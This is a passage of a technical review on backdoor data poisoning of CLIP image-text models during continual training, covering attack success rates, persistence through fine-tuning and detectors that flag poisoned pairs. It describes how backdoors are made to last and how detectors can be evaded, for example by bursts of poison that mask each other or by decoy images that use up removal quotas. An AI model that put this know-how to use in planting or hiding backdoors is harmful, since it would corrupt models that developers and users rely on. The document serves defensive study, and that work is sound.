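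The minimum number of poisoned pairs an attack needs depends heavily on the training set-up. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, Bansal and colleagues measured almost twice the success rate that Carlini and Terzis did. Their longer training, 64 passes instead of 30, can't fully explain the difference. Their 75-pair attack used poisoned pairs 4,800 times in total and succeeded 95% of the time, while the 300-pair attack by Carlini and Terzis used them 9,000 times and succeeded 50% of the time. The studies also used different optimisers and captions. Batch size may have contributed too. Bansal and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024, so each poisoned pair probably had more influence on a training step.

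The example stream is outside the range of these backdoor experiments. Its archive of 15 million pairs contains 75 poisoned ones, which are used at most 225 times in training. Bansal and colleagues showed that 75 pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor, but their result doesn't establish that 75 would be enough in this stream.

The poisoned share of the training data may still be the better guide to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that language models' errors on clean text rose roughly as a power of that share. They did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than a backdoor needs. At a poisoned share of 0.0005%, general damage would probably be too small to reveal a backdoor to a developer.

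### Stored pairs, repeated exposure and changed weights

Poisoned pairs can accumulate in the archive, the model can train on them repeatedly, and their effect can accumulate in its weights. These three kinds of buildup don't always increase together, and they call for different responses.

Stored poison is the 75 poisoned pairs in the archive. It doesn't affect the model until the developer trains on it, and deleting the pairs removes it completely.

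A model's exposure to poisoned pairs can grow even when no new poison arrives, because each replay or extra pass uses the same pairs again. A few passes may be enough to have an effect. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) used Conceptual Captions to test backdoors with triggers in the text instead of the image. Within two or three passes, the attacker's target ranked first in more than 40% of tests. In a separate test, 50 to 75 poisoned examples were enough to put the target in the top five results more than 80% of the time. An image backdoor might develop at a different speed, but the finding makes it risky to assume that a short update is harmless. The developer can limit this exposure by training for fewer passes or replaying less.

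Deleting poisoned pairs does not repair a checkpoint that has already learned from them. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million pairs, and trained it for five more passes on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 94.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. Extensive earlier training on clean data did not protect the model. However, the poisoning rate in that update was 0.3%, 600 times the rate in the worked example.

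Nobody appears to have tested whether small doses of poison in successive CLIP updates add up to a backdoor. The nearest evidence again comes from Souly and colleagues, who resumed training a language model from a checkpoint halfway through its run. They put poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, so a few clean batches between doses did not erase the effect. But a gap of four batches is tiny compared with an update of 3 million pairs, so a CLIP model might lose a weak association before the next dose arrives.

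The effect of repeated poisoning may not be gradual either. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training language models on texts that mixed true and false versions of the same facts. The models' preferences often stayed stable for many checkpoints and then switched abruptly to the false answer. False versions made up between 10% and 100% of that training data, so the result is only an analogy for a CLIP stream with a few poisoned pairs per million. If backdoors develop in a similar way, a low attack success rate at the fourth update would be weak evidence that the rate will stay low at the fifth.

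## Whether a backdoor survives later updates

A backdoor from one update might be gone a few checkpoints later. Further training on clean images keeps changing the weights behind the backdoor and does nothing to reinforce it, even if it doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger.

Most of the evidence on whether backdoors persist comes from small classifiers that learn a few labelled classes at a time. The CLIP experiments use captions, but they test only one round of clean fine-tuning rather than a series of updates.

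### Ordinary backdoors fade

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) present a new attack on CLIP and measure how well older attacks last. They started from OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained it on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean pairs.

| Type of trigger (name of attack) | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
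|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 97.0% | 64.5% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blended) | 99.6% | 57.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 98.4% | 32.5% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image (SSBA) | 50.3% | 3.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened all five backdoors, but the patch trigger still worked on nearly two-thirds of test images. Clean accuracy fell by about four percentage points, so the model was losing useful capabilities too.

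Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, followed backdoors over a longer sequence, using labelled classes. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, which a model learned one after another, much as CLIP would go through updates. They planted three existing types of backdoor in the first task, and all three weakened as the model learned the later tasks. In one example, the attacks were meant to make the model label a dog as a cat. One failed at the second task, another at the third and the last at the fourth. Heat maps showed that the image regions influencing the model shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

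The models in these tests used two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises a model for departing from its previous version's outputs, and deep generative replay trains a model on artificial examples of earlier tasks. Evidently, a method can preserve what a model knows about ordinary images without preserving a backdoor.

### Backdoors designed to last in classifiers

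Guo and colleagues then designed attacks to survive later tasks, with two kinds of attacker in mind. In the "blind" attack, the developer unknowingly uses tampered code to calculate the loss. The attacker never sees the data or the training run, but the code adds the trigger to some training images and alters the loss. The code runs during every task, so it can keep preserving the backdoor.

The "latent" attack is a better test of persistence because the attacker controls training for only one task, and all later training uses clean data and code the attacker has not altered. The attack concentrates the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for classifying clean images, because these tend to change least. In one test, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. When Guo and colleagues put the backdoor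 in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the second task.

The latent attack's success rate averaged about 90% across 36 combinations of six continual-learning algorithms, two types of network and three datasets (two of handwritten digits plus CIFAR-10). The lowest rate was 82%. Four of the algorithms restrict changes to what the model has learned (LwF, elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and context-dependent gating), and two use replay (deep generative replay and A-GEM). The backdoor can still weaken slowly. In a separate test on text classification, success averaged 93.4% over ten tasks but was down to 85% at the last one.

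The defences SentiNet and I-BAU barely affected the latent attack, whose success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. SentiNet looks for a region of an image that forces the same label when pasted onto other images. I-BAU searches for changes to images that act like a trigger and trains the model to ignore them. Guo and colleagues had modified the attack to evade each defence, so these results apply to an attacker who knows which defence the developer will use.

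The latent attacker controls a training run, and so has much more power than an attacker who can only plant image-caption pairs on the web. The main experiments poisoned 5% of the images in the first task, 500 times the rate that Carlini and Terzis used on captions. The results are therefore more relevant to a developer who downloads someone else's checkpoint and continues training it.

The stable-neuron explanation may also hold only in the setting where it was tested. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that the important neurons do not stay stable in class-incremental learning, where the model must choose among all the classes it has learned so far without being told which task an image belongs to.

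Class-incremental learning is much harder than the task-based learning in the earlier experiments. Elastic weight consolidation reached 86% accuracy on the five CIFAR-10 tasks in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, but only 18% on a class-incremental version in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025). The networks and training also differed between the two experiments.

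According to the ICML paper, class-incremental models keep knowledge of earlier tasks in their shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. The paper's attack ties the trigger to those layers. Its success rate was still high at the end of training on every benchmark, while existing attacks weakened substantially. The attacker hides manipulated examples in early training data and uses a separate stand-in model to choose a trigger that should keep working as the real model changes. The attacker needs no control over the developer's training, so this attack is closer to web poisoning than the latent attack is.

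The two papers disagree about which parts of a network stay stable, but in both, a backdoor lasts when it depends on something that later training doesn't change. Neither paper shows which parts of CLIP's encoders would stay stable through updates on new captions. Both also tested updates that bring a separate set of classes, whereas new captions bring a gradual mix of old and new subjects.

### Damage that spreads from one poisoned task

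Poison in one task can also harm what a model learns in others. Pawlak and colleagues studied this with labelled classes and measured lost accuracy. Their attack has no trigger and no target, so the results don't show whether a backdoor would persist.

They blurred training images from one or both of the two classes in the third of the five CIFAR-10 tasks. They then compared a model that learned the tasks in sequence, using LwF, with one trained on all of them jointly. The table shows the change in final accuracy relative to clean training, in percentage points.

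| Training | Blurred classes | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One | −47.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −9.3 |
| In sequence | One | −8.3 | −18.5 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| Joint | Both | −93.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −18.2 |
| In sequence | Both | −10.3 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |

Joint training confined the damage to the poisoned task. When the tasks were trained in sequence, blurring one class harmed every other task and did more damage overall than in joint training. Blurring both classes did less damage overall in sequential training than in joint training. However, the sequential model had less accuracy to lose, since it reached only 60.5% on clean data, compared with 93.1% for joint training.

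Pawlak and colleagues attribute the spread to the other data present while the model learns from the poison. In joint training, clean images from the other classes are included throughout and preserve the model's knowledge of those classes. In sequential training, the model trains on the poisoned task alone. If only one of the task's two classes is blurred, the model can tell them apart by sharpness, and nothing in the data corrects that shortcut.

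An experiment with replay supports this explanation. When Pawlak and colleagues gave a model a memory of 2,000 clean images, the damage to other tasks disappeared, although accuracy on the poisoned task still fell. They acknowledge that a memory guaranteed to be clean is unrealistic.

Making LwF's penalty ten times stronger reduced the damage to later tasks by about 40% but more than doubled the damage to earlier ones.

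This kind of attack would be difficult to carry out on a web stream because it required corrupting nearly every image in the affected classes and was much weaker when 20% of them stayed clean. A few hundred poisoned pairs among millions would not keep a model from training on clean data.

### A persistent backdoor in CLIP

The new attack in *BadCLIP++* does target CLIP and captions. At the same 0.3% poisoning rate as the older attacks, it succeeded on 99.99% of test images, while clean accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 58.9%. Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that attack success stayed above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but their tables contradict this. For the eleven defences that are detectors or filters, they report how often the defence detects the attack or the poisoned data. The table shows the other eight.

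| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | After poisoning | 99.99% | 54.1% |
| TSC | After poisoning | 99.99% | 55.5% |
| CleanCLIP | After poisoning | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | After poisoning | 96.32% | 53.2% |
| ABL | During training | 99.91% | 45.6% |
| UBT | During training | 98.67% | 57.2% |
| RoCLIP | During training | 97.05% | 57.0% |
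| SafeCLIP | During training | 0.37% | 15.2% |

Attack success stayed above 99.90% in only four of the eight results. SafeCLIP stopped the attack almost completely, but left the model so inaccurate that it is nearly useless. Even without poison, a model trained with SafeCLIP in this set-up reached only 20.9% accuracy. In the other seven results the backdoor was still very persistent, especially compared with the patch trigger, whose attack success fell to 64.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

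Part of this persistence comes from the attacker's control of the training run that creates the backdoor. Without the parts of the method that need this control, attack success started at 98.9%, then fell to 93.4% after ordinary fine-tuning or to 81.1% after CleanCLIP, the repair method from Bansal and colleagues. These figures are more relevant to a poisoned stream.

The attacker also used OpenAI's public CLIP model to design the trigger, but keeping a developer's own checkpoint private may not help much. Poisoned pairs designed with the ResNet-50 model also had a 98.7% success rate on a CLIP model with a different image encoder, ViT-B/32.

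### Why clean training might leave a backdoor alone

Liang and colleagues explain the persistence with an argument about gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered images paired with the target caption, which is low when the backdoor works. Let $g_b$ be its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean pairs. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_c$, and the backdoor's loss then changes by

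$$\Delta L_b\le-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how sharply the backdoor's loss curves near the current weights. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, $g_b\cdot g_c$ is positive and the first term lowers the backdoor's loss. The second term can raise it, but it shrinks faster as the learning rate falls. Rearranging the formula shows that a clean step cannot increase the backdoor's loss as long as

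$$\eta\le\frac{2\,(g_b\cdot g_c)}{\kappa\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2}$$

The gradients should agree when triggered images have almost the same embeddings as real images of the target. If the target is a banana, clean training keeps photographs of bananas close to the word "banana", so triggered images with nearly the same embeddings would stay close to it too. The proof requires $m>c\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the average embeddings of triggered images and real target images, and $m$ is the distance between the average embeddings of target images and other images. The factor $c$ is at least 1 and is larger when changes to the weights affect some directions in the embedding space much more than others.

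This guarantee limits the backdoor's loss but does not directly ensure its success rate. It applies only to one small step at a time, in a region where the loss curves gently. A full update at the high learning rates that worked best in TiC-CLIP could easily break these conditions.

The measured agreement between the gradients was also weak. Their cosine similarity was positive in 75% of batches but averaged only 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees, so clean training was on average close to neutral for the backdoor. For BadCLIP, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, the average was slightly below zero, yet the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time after clean fine-tuning. A backdoor can evidently survive one round of training even when the gradients don't agree.

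Related attacks in other settings also aim to make backdoors survive fine-tuning. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) uses continual-learning methods to move a backdoored model to a region where the loss curves gently and fine-tuning has less effect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) aligns the gradients of poisoned and clean data in language models. It reports over 99% persistence across sequences of tasks, so the approach can work beyond a single round of fine-tuning, at least with text.

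### What replay, weight penalties and frozen modules preserve

Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that replaying poisoned pairs is especially dangerous for contrastive models such as CLIP, because each repetition reinforces the backdoor in the encoder. They offer no experiments to support this.

The effect should depend on how many poisoned pairs the developer replays. In the earlier five-update example, with a fixed training budget, the developer replays about 15 per update. That may be too few to create a backdoor, but maintaining an existing one could take fewer. Guo and colleagues did not compare memories with and without poisoned examples, so their experiments don't settle this.

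Replaying only clean pairs might help a backdoor survive, even though it doesn't reinforce the trigger. Replay preserves the model's ordinary knowledge, which could also preserve a backdoor that relies on the same weights or embeddings.

LwF penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs on images from the new task. Those images rarely contain the trigger, so the penalty does little to preserve the model's response to it. This could explain why ordinary backdoors faded under LwF.

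Elastic weight consolidation protects individual weights according to their importance for earlier data. If that importance is an average over training examples and a share $p$ of them is poisoned, the importance of weight $n$ is

$$F_n=(1-p)\,F_n^{\text{clean}}+p\,F_n^{\text{poisoned}}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the poisoned examples count for one ten-thousandth of the average. The method would therefore give little protection to a weight that matters only to the backdoor, unless that weight had an enormous effect on those examples. It would give much more protection to weights that also matter for clean images. The latent attack uses weights that matter for both, which is consistent with its high success rate under this method.

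The direct measurements are less conclusive. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that its weights changed about 40% less under the four algorithms that restrict changes than under the two that use replay. Yet the latent attack succeeded about 90% of the time with both groups. The researchers had spread the backdoor over more neurons when attacking the replay algorithms, which may have hidden a difference between the groups.

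A backdoor survives most reliably when the weights are frozen, provided the triggered image still passes through the same modules. If neither encoder changes, the image and the target caption keep the same embeddings. *Attack on Prompt* raises this concern about prompt-based continual learning, in which a developer trains small added inputs, called prompts, for a pretrained model. Because this method retains knowledge from earlier tasks well, it could also retain poisoned knowledge.

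However, a new module can use the frozen embeddings differently. Liang and colleagues kept poisoned CLIP encoders fixed and trained a classifier on their embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled classes. The BadNets patch's success rate fell from 97% in zero-shot classification to 0.2% with the trained classifier. Their new attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time with the trained classifier. Carlini and Terzis had also seen a difference between zero-shot use and a trained classifier, and these results suggest that the difference depends on the attack. The encoder still contained the BadNets backdoor, so the patch would work again if a developer went back to classifying images with captions.

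## Finding poisoned images by their sparse neighbourhoods

A developer can use a backdoored model's embeddings to find the poisoned images. The model places triggered images near the target caption, so a poisoned image will usually have no close neighbours in a small random sample of the training data. Huang and colleagues built a detector on this observation. It examines only the images, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

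### How the detector scores an image

The developer first trains CLIP on the untrusted dataset, including any poison. The image encoder then converts every training image to an embedding, and the detector compares the embeddings in random batches. Images in sparse neighbourhoods get high scores, and the developer removes the highest-scoring pairs before training a new model.

The simplest score is k-dist, the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, written $d_k(q)$. A large value can be misleading, because some ordinary subjects are also thinly spread. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-dist with those of its neighbours:

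$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings. A higher score means that they are emptier.

As a toy example, put five clean images on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a poisoned image at 10. Let $k$ be 2. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its k-dist is 7. Those neighbours have k-dists of 2 and 1, which gives the poisoned image a score of

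$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac72+\tfrac71\right)=5.25$$

The clean image in the middle scores 1, and the two at the ends of the clean group score 2. Any threshold between 2 and 5.25 removes only the poisoned image.

Huang and colleagues also used a refinement called DAO, which Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, developed for outliers in general. SLOF treats density as if it fell in proportion to distance. But in a space with $m$ dimensions, the volume of a neighbourhood grows with the $m$-th power of its radius, so a ratio of distances understates the ratio of densities. DAO therefore raises each ratio to a power:

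$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data varies around $o$. Huang and colleagues estimate it from the distances $d(o,s)$ between $o$ and its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}(o)=\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s\in N_k(o)}\log\frac{d(o,s)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

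The estimated local dimensionality is high when most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, as they do in a high-dimensional space. The correction raises a distance ratio of 1.2 to 2.5 where the local dimensionality is 5, and to 6.2 where it is 10. In tests on more than 800 datasets unrelated to CLIP backdoors, Anderberg and colleagues found that DAO outperformed SLOF, especially when the dimensionality varied within a dataset.

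Scoring is fast because each image is compared only with others in its batch. Huang and colleagues report that cleaning a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions takes less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. At that speed, the same GPUs could score a billion images in four or five days. Training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings takes much longer.

### Results on a fixed dataset

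Huang and colleagues poisoned Conceptual Captions with triggers including patches, faint overlays, stripes, warping, a photo filter and combinations of these. They found that detectors designed for classifiers trained on labelled data can fail on CLIP, while methods based on local density were highly accurate.

Chen and colleagues later tested DAO against nine attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. They poisoned 0.5% of Conceptual Captions, then trained on the pairs that DAO kept.

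| Attack | AUROC | False positive rate at full recall | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.953 | 2.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 0.845 | 3.3% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Patch designed to activate chosen neurons (Trojan) | 0.968 | 5.5% | 93.1% | 1.6% |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image (ISSBA) | 0.942 | 8.1% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
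| Clean-label (LC) | 0.827 | 18.9% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.956 | 7.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Multimodal poisoning (mmPoison) | 0.971 | 11.1% | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Trigger optimised against CLIP (BadCLIP) | 0.942 | 8.7% | 98.9% | 11.6% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.961 | 5.6% | 80.4% | 0.2% |

The detection figures in the first two rows contradict each other. If DAO catches every patch-poisoned pair while flagging only 2.1% of clean pairs, each poisoned pair must rank above at least 97.9% of the clean ones. The AUROC must then be at least 0.979, but Chen and colleagues report 0.953. For the faint overlay, the minimum is 0.967 and they report 0.845. The other seven rows are consistent, but they come from a comparison designed to present a competing detector. That detector also uses the captions, and its average AUROC was 0.987 against 0.929 for DAO.

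Among the seven consistent rows, the clean-label attack was the hardest to detect. In this attack, the image shows what its caption names, and the attacker only adds the trigger. A triggered photograph of a banana therefore still has other banana photographs as close neighbours, even in a small batch. This is probably why DAO had to flag almost a fifth of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned one.

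A developer could remove the highest-scoring tenth of the data. Judging by the false positive rates, this would remove all the poisoned pairs in five of the seven attacks, but not in the other two, clean-label and mmPoison. It would also be wasteful at low poisoning rates. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, the developer would remove about 1,000 pairs for each poisoned one.

Filtering cut the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 3.7%. Clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 59.7% for training on clean data. These models were far more accurate than any trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, so they must have started from pretrained weights. The experiment is therefore fairly close to one update of an existing model. In three of the nine cases, the attack still worked on roughly a tenth of test images after the update.

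### What it finds in unpoisoned data

In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, and it still flagged suspicious images. Some were placeholders for missing pictures, and others didn't match their captions. A high score therefore doesn't prove an attack, but removing such pairs probably does little harm.

The detector also led Huang and colleagues to the 798 birthday-cake pictures behind the accidental backdoor. When they tested that backdoor on a public OpenCLIP model, they added the cake caption to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The backdoor would be much less likely to matter in an application that never offers a similar caption as an option.

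The detector looks for sparse neighbourhoods but finds hundreds of near-identical cake pictures, probably because it compares each image only with others in the same random batch. The cakes make up about 0.03% of the dataset, so a batch of 1,024 images contains 0.3 of them on average. A cake picture is usually the only one in its batch, so its nearest neighbours there are ordinary images. If the detector compared it with the whole dataset, its nearest neighbours would be other cakes, and it would no longer look isolated.

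### When poison arrives in a burst

The detector thus depends both on what the model has learned and on poisoned images being rare in each batch. Its code uses $k=16$ by default, according to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the documentation. If a batch contains at least 16 other poisoned images, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours can all be poisoned too.

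The table shows how likely this is in random batches of 1,024 images. It is a calculation, not an experimental result.

| Poisoning rate in the data being scored | Poisoned images per batch, on average | Chance that a poisoned image has at least 16 poisoned companions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 6% |
| 2% | 20 | 87% |
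| 5% | 51 | Almost 100% |

If we add two more poisoned images to the toy example, at positions 10.1 and 10.2, next to the one at 10, and keep $k$ at 2, the three poisoned images score 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The clean images at the ends of their group still score 2, so removing the highest-scoring images would discard clean images and keep all the poisoned ones. Statisticians call this masking. A cluster of anomalies can distort the statistics enough to hide all its members, as *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, explains.

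Fewer companions also weaken the signal. Suppose a poisoned image has $c$ poisoned companions in its batch, with $c$ less than $k$, and they all lie close together. Their k-dists are then almost the same, because each still has to reach out to clean images to find its $k$-th neighbour. If $R$ is the average distance ratio for the clean neighbours, the score is roughly

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k\approx\frac{c+(k-c)R}{k}$$

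With $k=16$ and $R=2$, a poisoned image scores 2 if it is isolated, about 1.7 if five other poisoned images are close to it, and about 1.4 if ten are.

In a stream, the poisoning rate can be high even if the attacker plants few pairs. For example, 300 poisoned pairs are 0.01% of an update with 3 million pairs but 2% of one with 15,000. A developer who makes small, frequent updates is therefore more exposed to bursts of poisoned pairs. Scoring pairs in the order they arrive would increase this exposure if the poisoned ones came from the same website or the same day's crawl.

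Chen and colleagues tested their own detector at poisoning rates of up to 10%, but they varied the rate for DAO only between 0.3% and 0.6%. DAO caught between 93% and 98% of poisoned pairs across five attacks, with little change as the rate rose. At those rates, a batch of 1,024 would contain only three to six poisoned images, so the results are weak evidence of how well DAO would work during bursts of 2% or more.

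Huang and colleagues note in their documentation that the default code relies on a low poisoning rate and random batches that reflect the rate in the full dataset. Where these conditions don't hold, they suggest comparing each image with a separate reference set, such as a small clean sample.

A continual-training archive could supply that reference set. In the earlier five-update example, the archive contained 75 poisoned pairs among 15 million. A random sample of 1,024 archived images would contain 0.005 poisoned ones on average, so it would almost always be clean. If the detector compares new images only with this sample, poisoned images in a burst can't count as one another's neighbours. However, anything else common in the new data but missing from the archive will also look sparse.

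Another solution is to look for unusually dense groups. *DIFT* (2026), a defence by Zhu, Jin and colleagues for contrastive models trained on images alone, uses the same k-dist but treats the images with the smallest values as suspects. They poisoned 1% of the training images and searched for neighbours across the training data instead of within small batches, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours could include other poisoned images. An earlier study of image-only models, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), measured the same clustering. On a normalised scale, the distance between triggered images was 0.0, compared with at least 0.56 between clean images of the same class.

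Poisoned images can produce both sparse and dense signals because they can be close to each other but far from everything else. The signal depends on how many of them the detector compares at once. A developer could run both tests on each update, the sparse test on small batches and the dense test across the whole update. The dense test would need a way to exclude ordinary duplicates, such as copies of a popular photograph from many websites. Zhu and colleagues excluded clean groups by comparing suspects with ten trusted images from each class, but a web crawl has no fixed list of classes.

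### Which model should supply the embeddings?

For a fixed dataset, the developer trains one model on all the data and uses its embeddings. In a stream, at least three models could supply the embeddings, and nobody appears to have compared them. The compute listed below is on top of the $C$ needed for an ordinary update, and the other entries are inferences from how the detector works.

| Source of embeddings | Extra cost | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
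|---|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | Scoring only | Triggers the model has already learned | New triggers |
| Updated checkpoint | About $C$, plus scoring | New triggers and old ones that survived | Poison too weak to affect one update |
| Fresh model trained on the new data | Up to about $C$, plus scoring | Triggers with enough poison in this update | Poison spread thinly over several updates |

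The previous checkpoint takes the least compute to use, but it has not been trained on the new pairs. If the trigger is new, the model has not learned to place triggered images near the target. It will probably place a street scene with a small patch in the corner among other street scenes, where its neighbourhood looks normal. The previous checkpoint would be useful mainly against an attacker who repeats a trigger that worked before.

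The updated checkpoint may have learned the new backdoor, so it should reveal it more clearly. The developer would train a trial version on all the new pairs, use it to score them, discard it and repeat the update from the previous checkpoint without the suspicious pairs. This roughly doubles the amount of training. Keeping the trial version instead would be risky, because filtering the data does not undo what the model has learned. When Zhu and colleagues omitted the model-repair step of their method, a backdoor on small labelled images still worked 86.4% of the time.

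A model trained from scratch on the new data has no backdoors from earlier updates, so its embeddings reflect only that data. Training from scratch with the compute of an ordinary update produces a weak model, as TiC-CLIP showed, but a detector may not need a strong one. Huang and colleagues found poison using embeddings from models that were also weak. The developer might save compute by training a smaller model, provided it learns the same backdoor as the full-sized one.

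All three options can detect poisoned images only after the model has learned the backdoor. This conflicts with training methods such as SafeCLIP, which are designed to prevent that learning. If such a method only partly succeeds, the detector could miss the poisoned images, which would then stay in the archive for later updates.

The same limitation applies to small doses. Fifteen poisoned pairs in one update may be too few to change how the model places triggered images, so the detector would miss them and they would enter the archive. If later doses do create a backdoor, the earlier pairs should also stand out, so it would make sense to score the whole archive again after each update. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, scoring 15 million images would take less than two hours on four A100s. The dates of the flagged pairs could also help the developer decide which older checkpoint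 to restore.

An update to CLIP's image encoder can change the embedding of every archived image, so rescoring the archive requires embedding all the images again. Incremental versions of the local outlier factor, such as the one in *An Efficient Outlier Detection Algorithm for Data Streaming* (2025), avoid recalculating the full dataset when new points arrive, but only if the old points haven't moved.

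### New subjects can look like poison

A rare new subject may resemble poison, because it too can form a small group away from other images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to the $k$-th neighbour to recognise images unlike those in a model's training data. Nobody seems to have measured how often DAO removes new subjects from a CLIP stream, but the batch calculation suggests that rarer ones are more at risk. A subject that makes up 0.1% of an update appears in about one image per batch, so that image has no neighbours of the same subject. A subject that makes up 5% appears in about 51 images, which can be neighbours to each other.

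This makes $k$ difficult to choose. Raising it from 16 to 64 would let the detector classify bursts of up to about 6% as sparse, but also clean subjects of that size.

Clean images of a new phone look like images of older phones, and their captions use many of the same words, so a model trained on them will probably place them near the older phones. Poisoned images have no such connection to the images around the target. An updated or fresh model should therefore separate new subjects from poison better than the previous checkpoint, which may not place an unfamiliar object correctly. If the developer relies on the previous checkpoint and removes the new subject, the model doesn't learn it, and the same problem recurs at the next update.

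Removing a fixed share of the pairs in each update discards some clean data even when there is no poison. It also lets an attacker use up the quota by adding odd but harmless images that score higher than the poisoned ones. A fixed score threshold avoids this, but scores may shift whenever an update changes the embeddings. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* describes a related attack on detectors that adjust their own thresholds, in which the attacker gradually feeds in borderline data until the detector accepts what it would once have flagged.

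Before relying on the filter, a developer could check whether it removes pairs more often when their captions contain words that were rare in earlier updates. A person could also inspect the flagged groups. If the images all show a new phone and the captions name that phone, the group is probably a new subject. If the images show a street, a plate of food and a horse but every caption mentions a banana, the group is probably poisoned.

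## Finding captions that do not match their images

When images of a street, a plate of food and a horse all have captions about bananas, the mismatch suggests that the pairs may be poisoned. A detector can look for such mismatches with an existing CLIP model and, unlike DAO, doesn't need a model that has learned the backdoor.

### Similarity scores and why they overlap

The simplest method measures the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then removes pairs below a cut-off. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tested it on a set of photographs in which the attacker had paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Clean pairs had similarities of around 0.25 and poisoned pairs around 0.15, and a cut-off of 0.20 stopped the attack. In searches for sheep, the highest-ranked aeroplane picture fell from about 2nd place to 49th on average, and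 ordinary searches worked almost as well as before.

Because this gap is small, the scores of clean and poisoned pairs can overlap considerably. Web captions often give a name or a joke instead of describing the picture, so many clean pairs have low similarity. Some poisoned pairs match by chance, such as a banana caption on a picture of a fruit bowl. In *VDC* (2023), which proposes a different data-cleaning method, a similarity cut-off of 0.2 caught only 28% to 52% of poisoned images in CIFAR-10.

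Chen and colleagues measured how much the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap on Conceptual Captions. Using the scores to detect pairs with the patch trigger gave an AUROC of 0.996, but catching every poisoned pair would have required discarding 34% of the clean ones.

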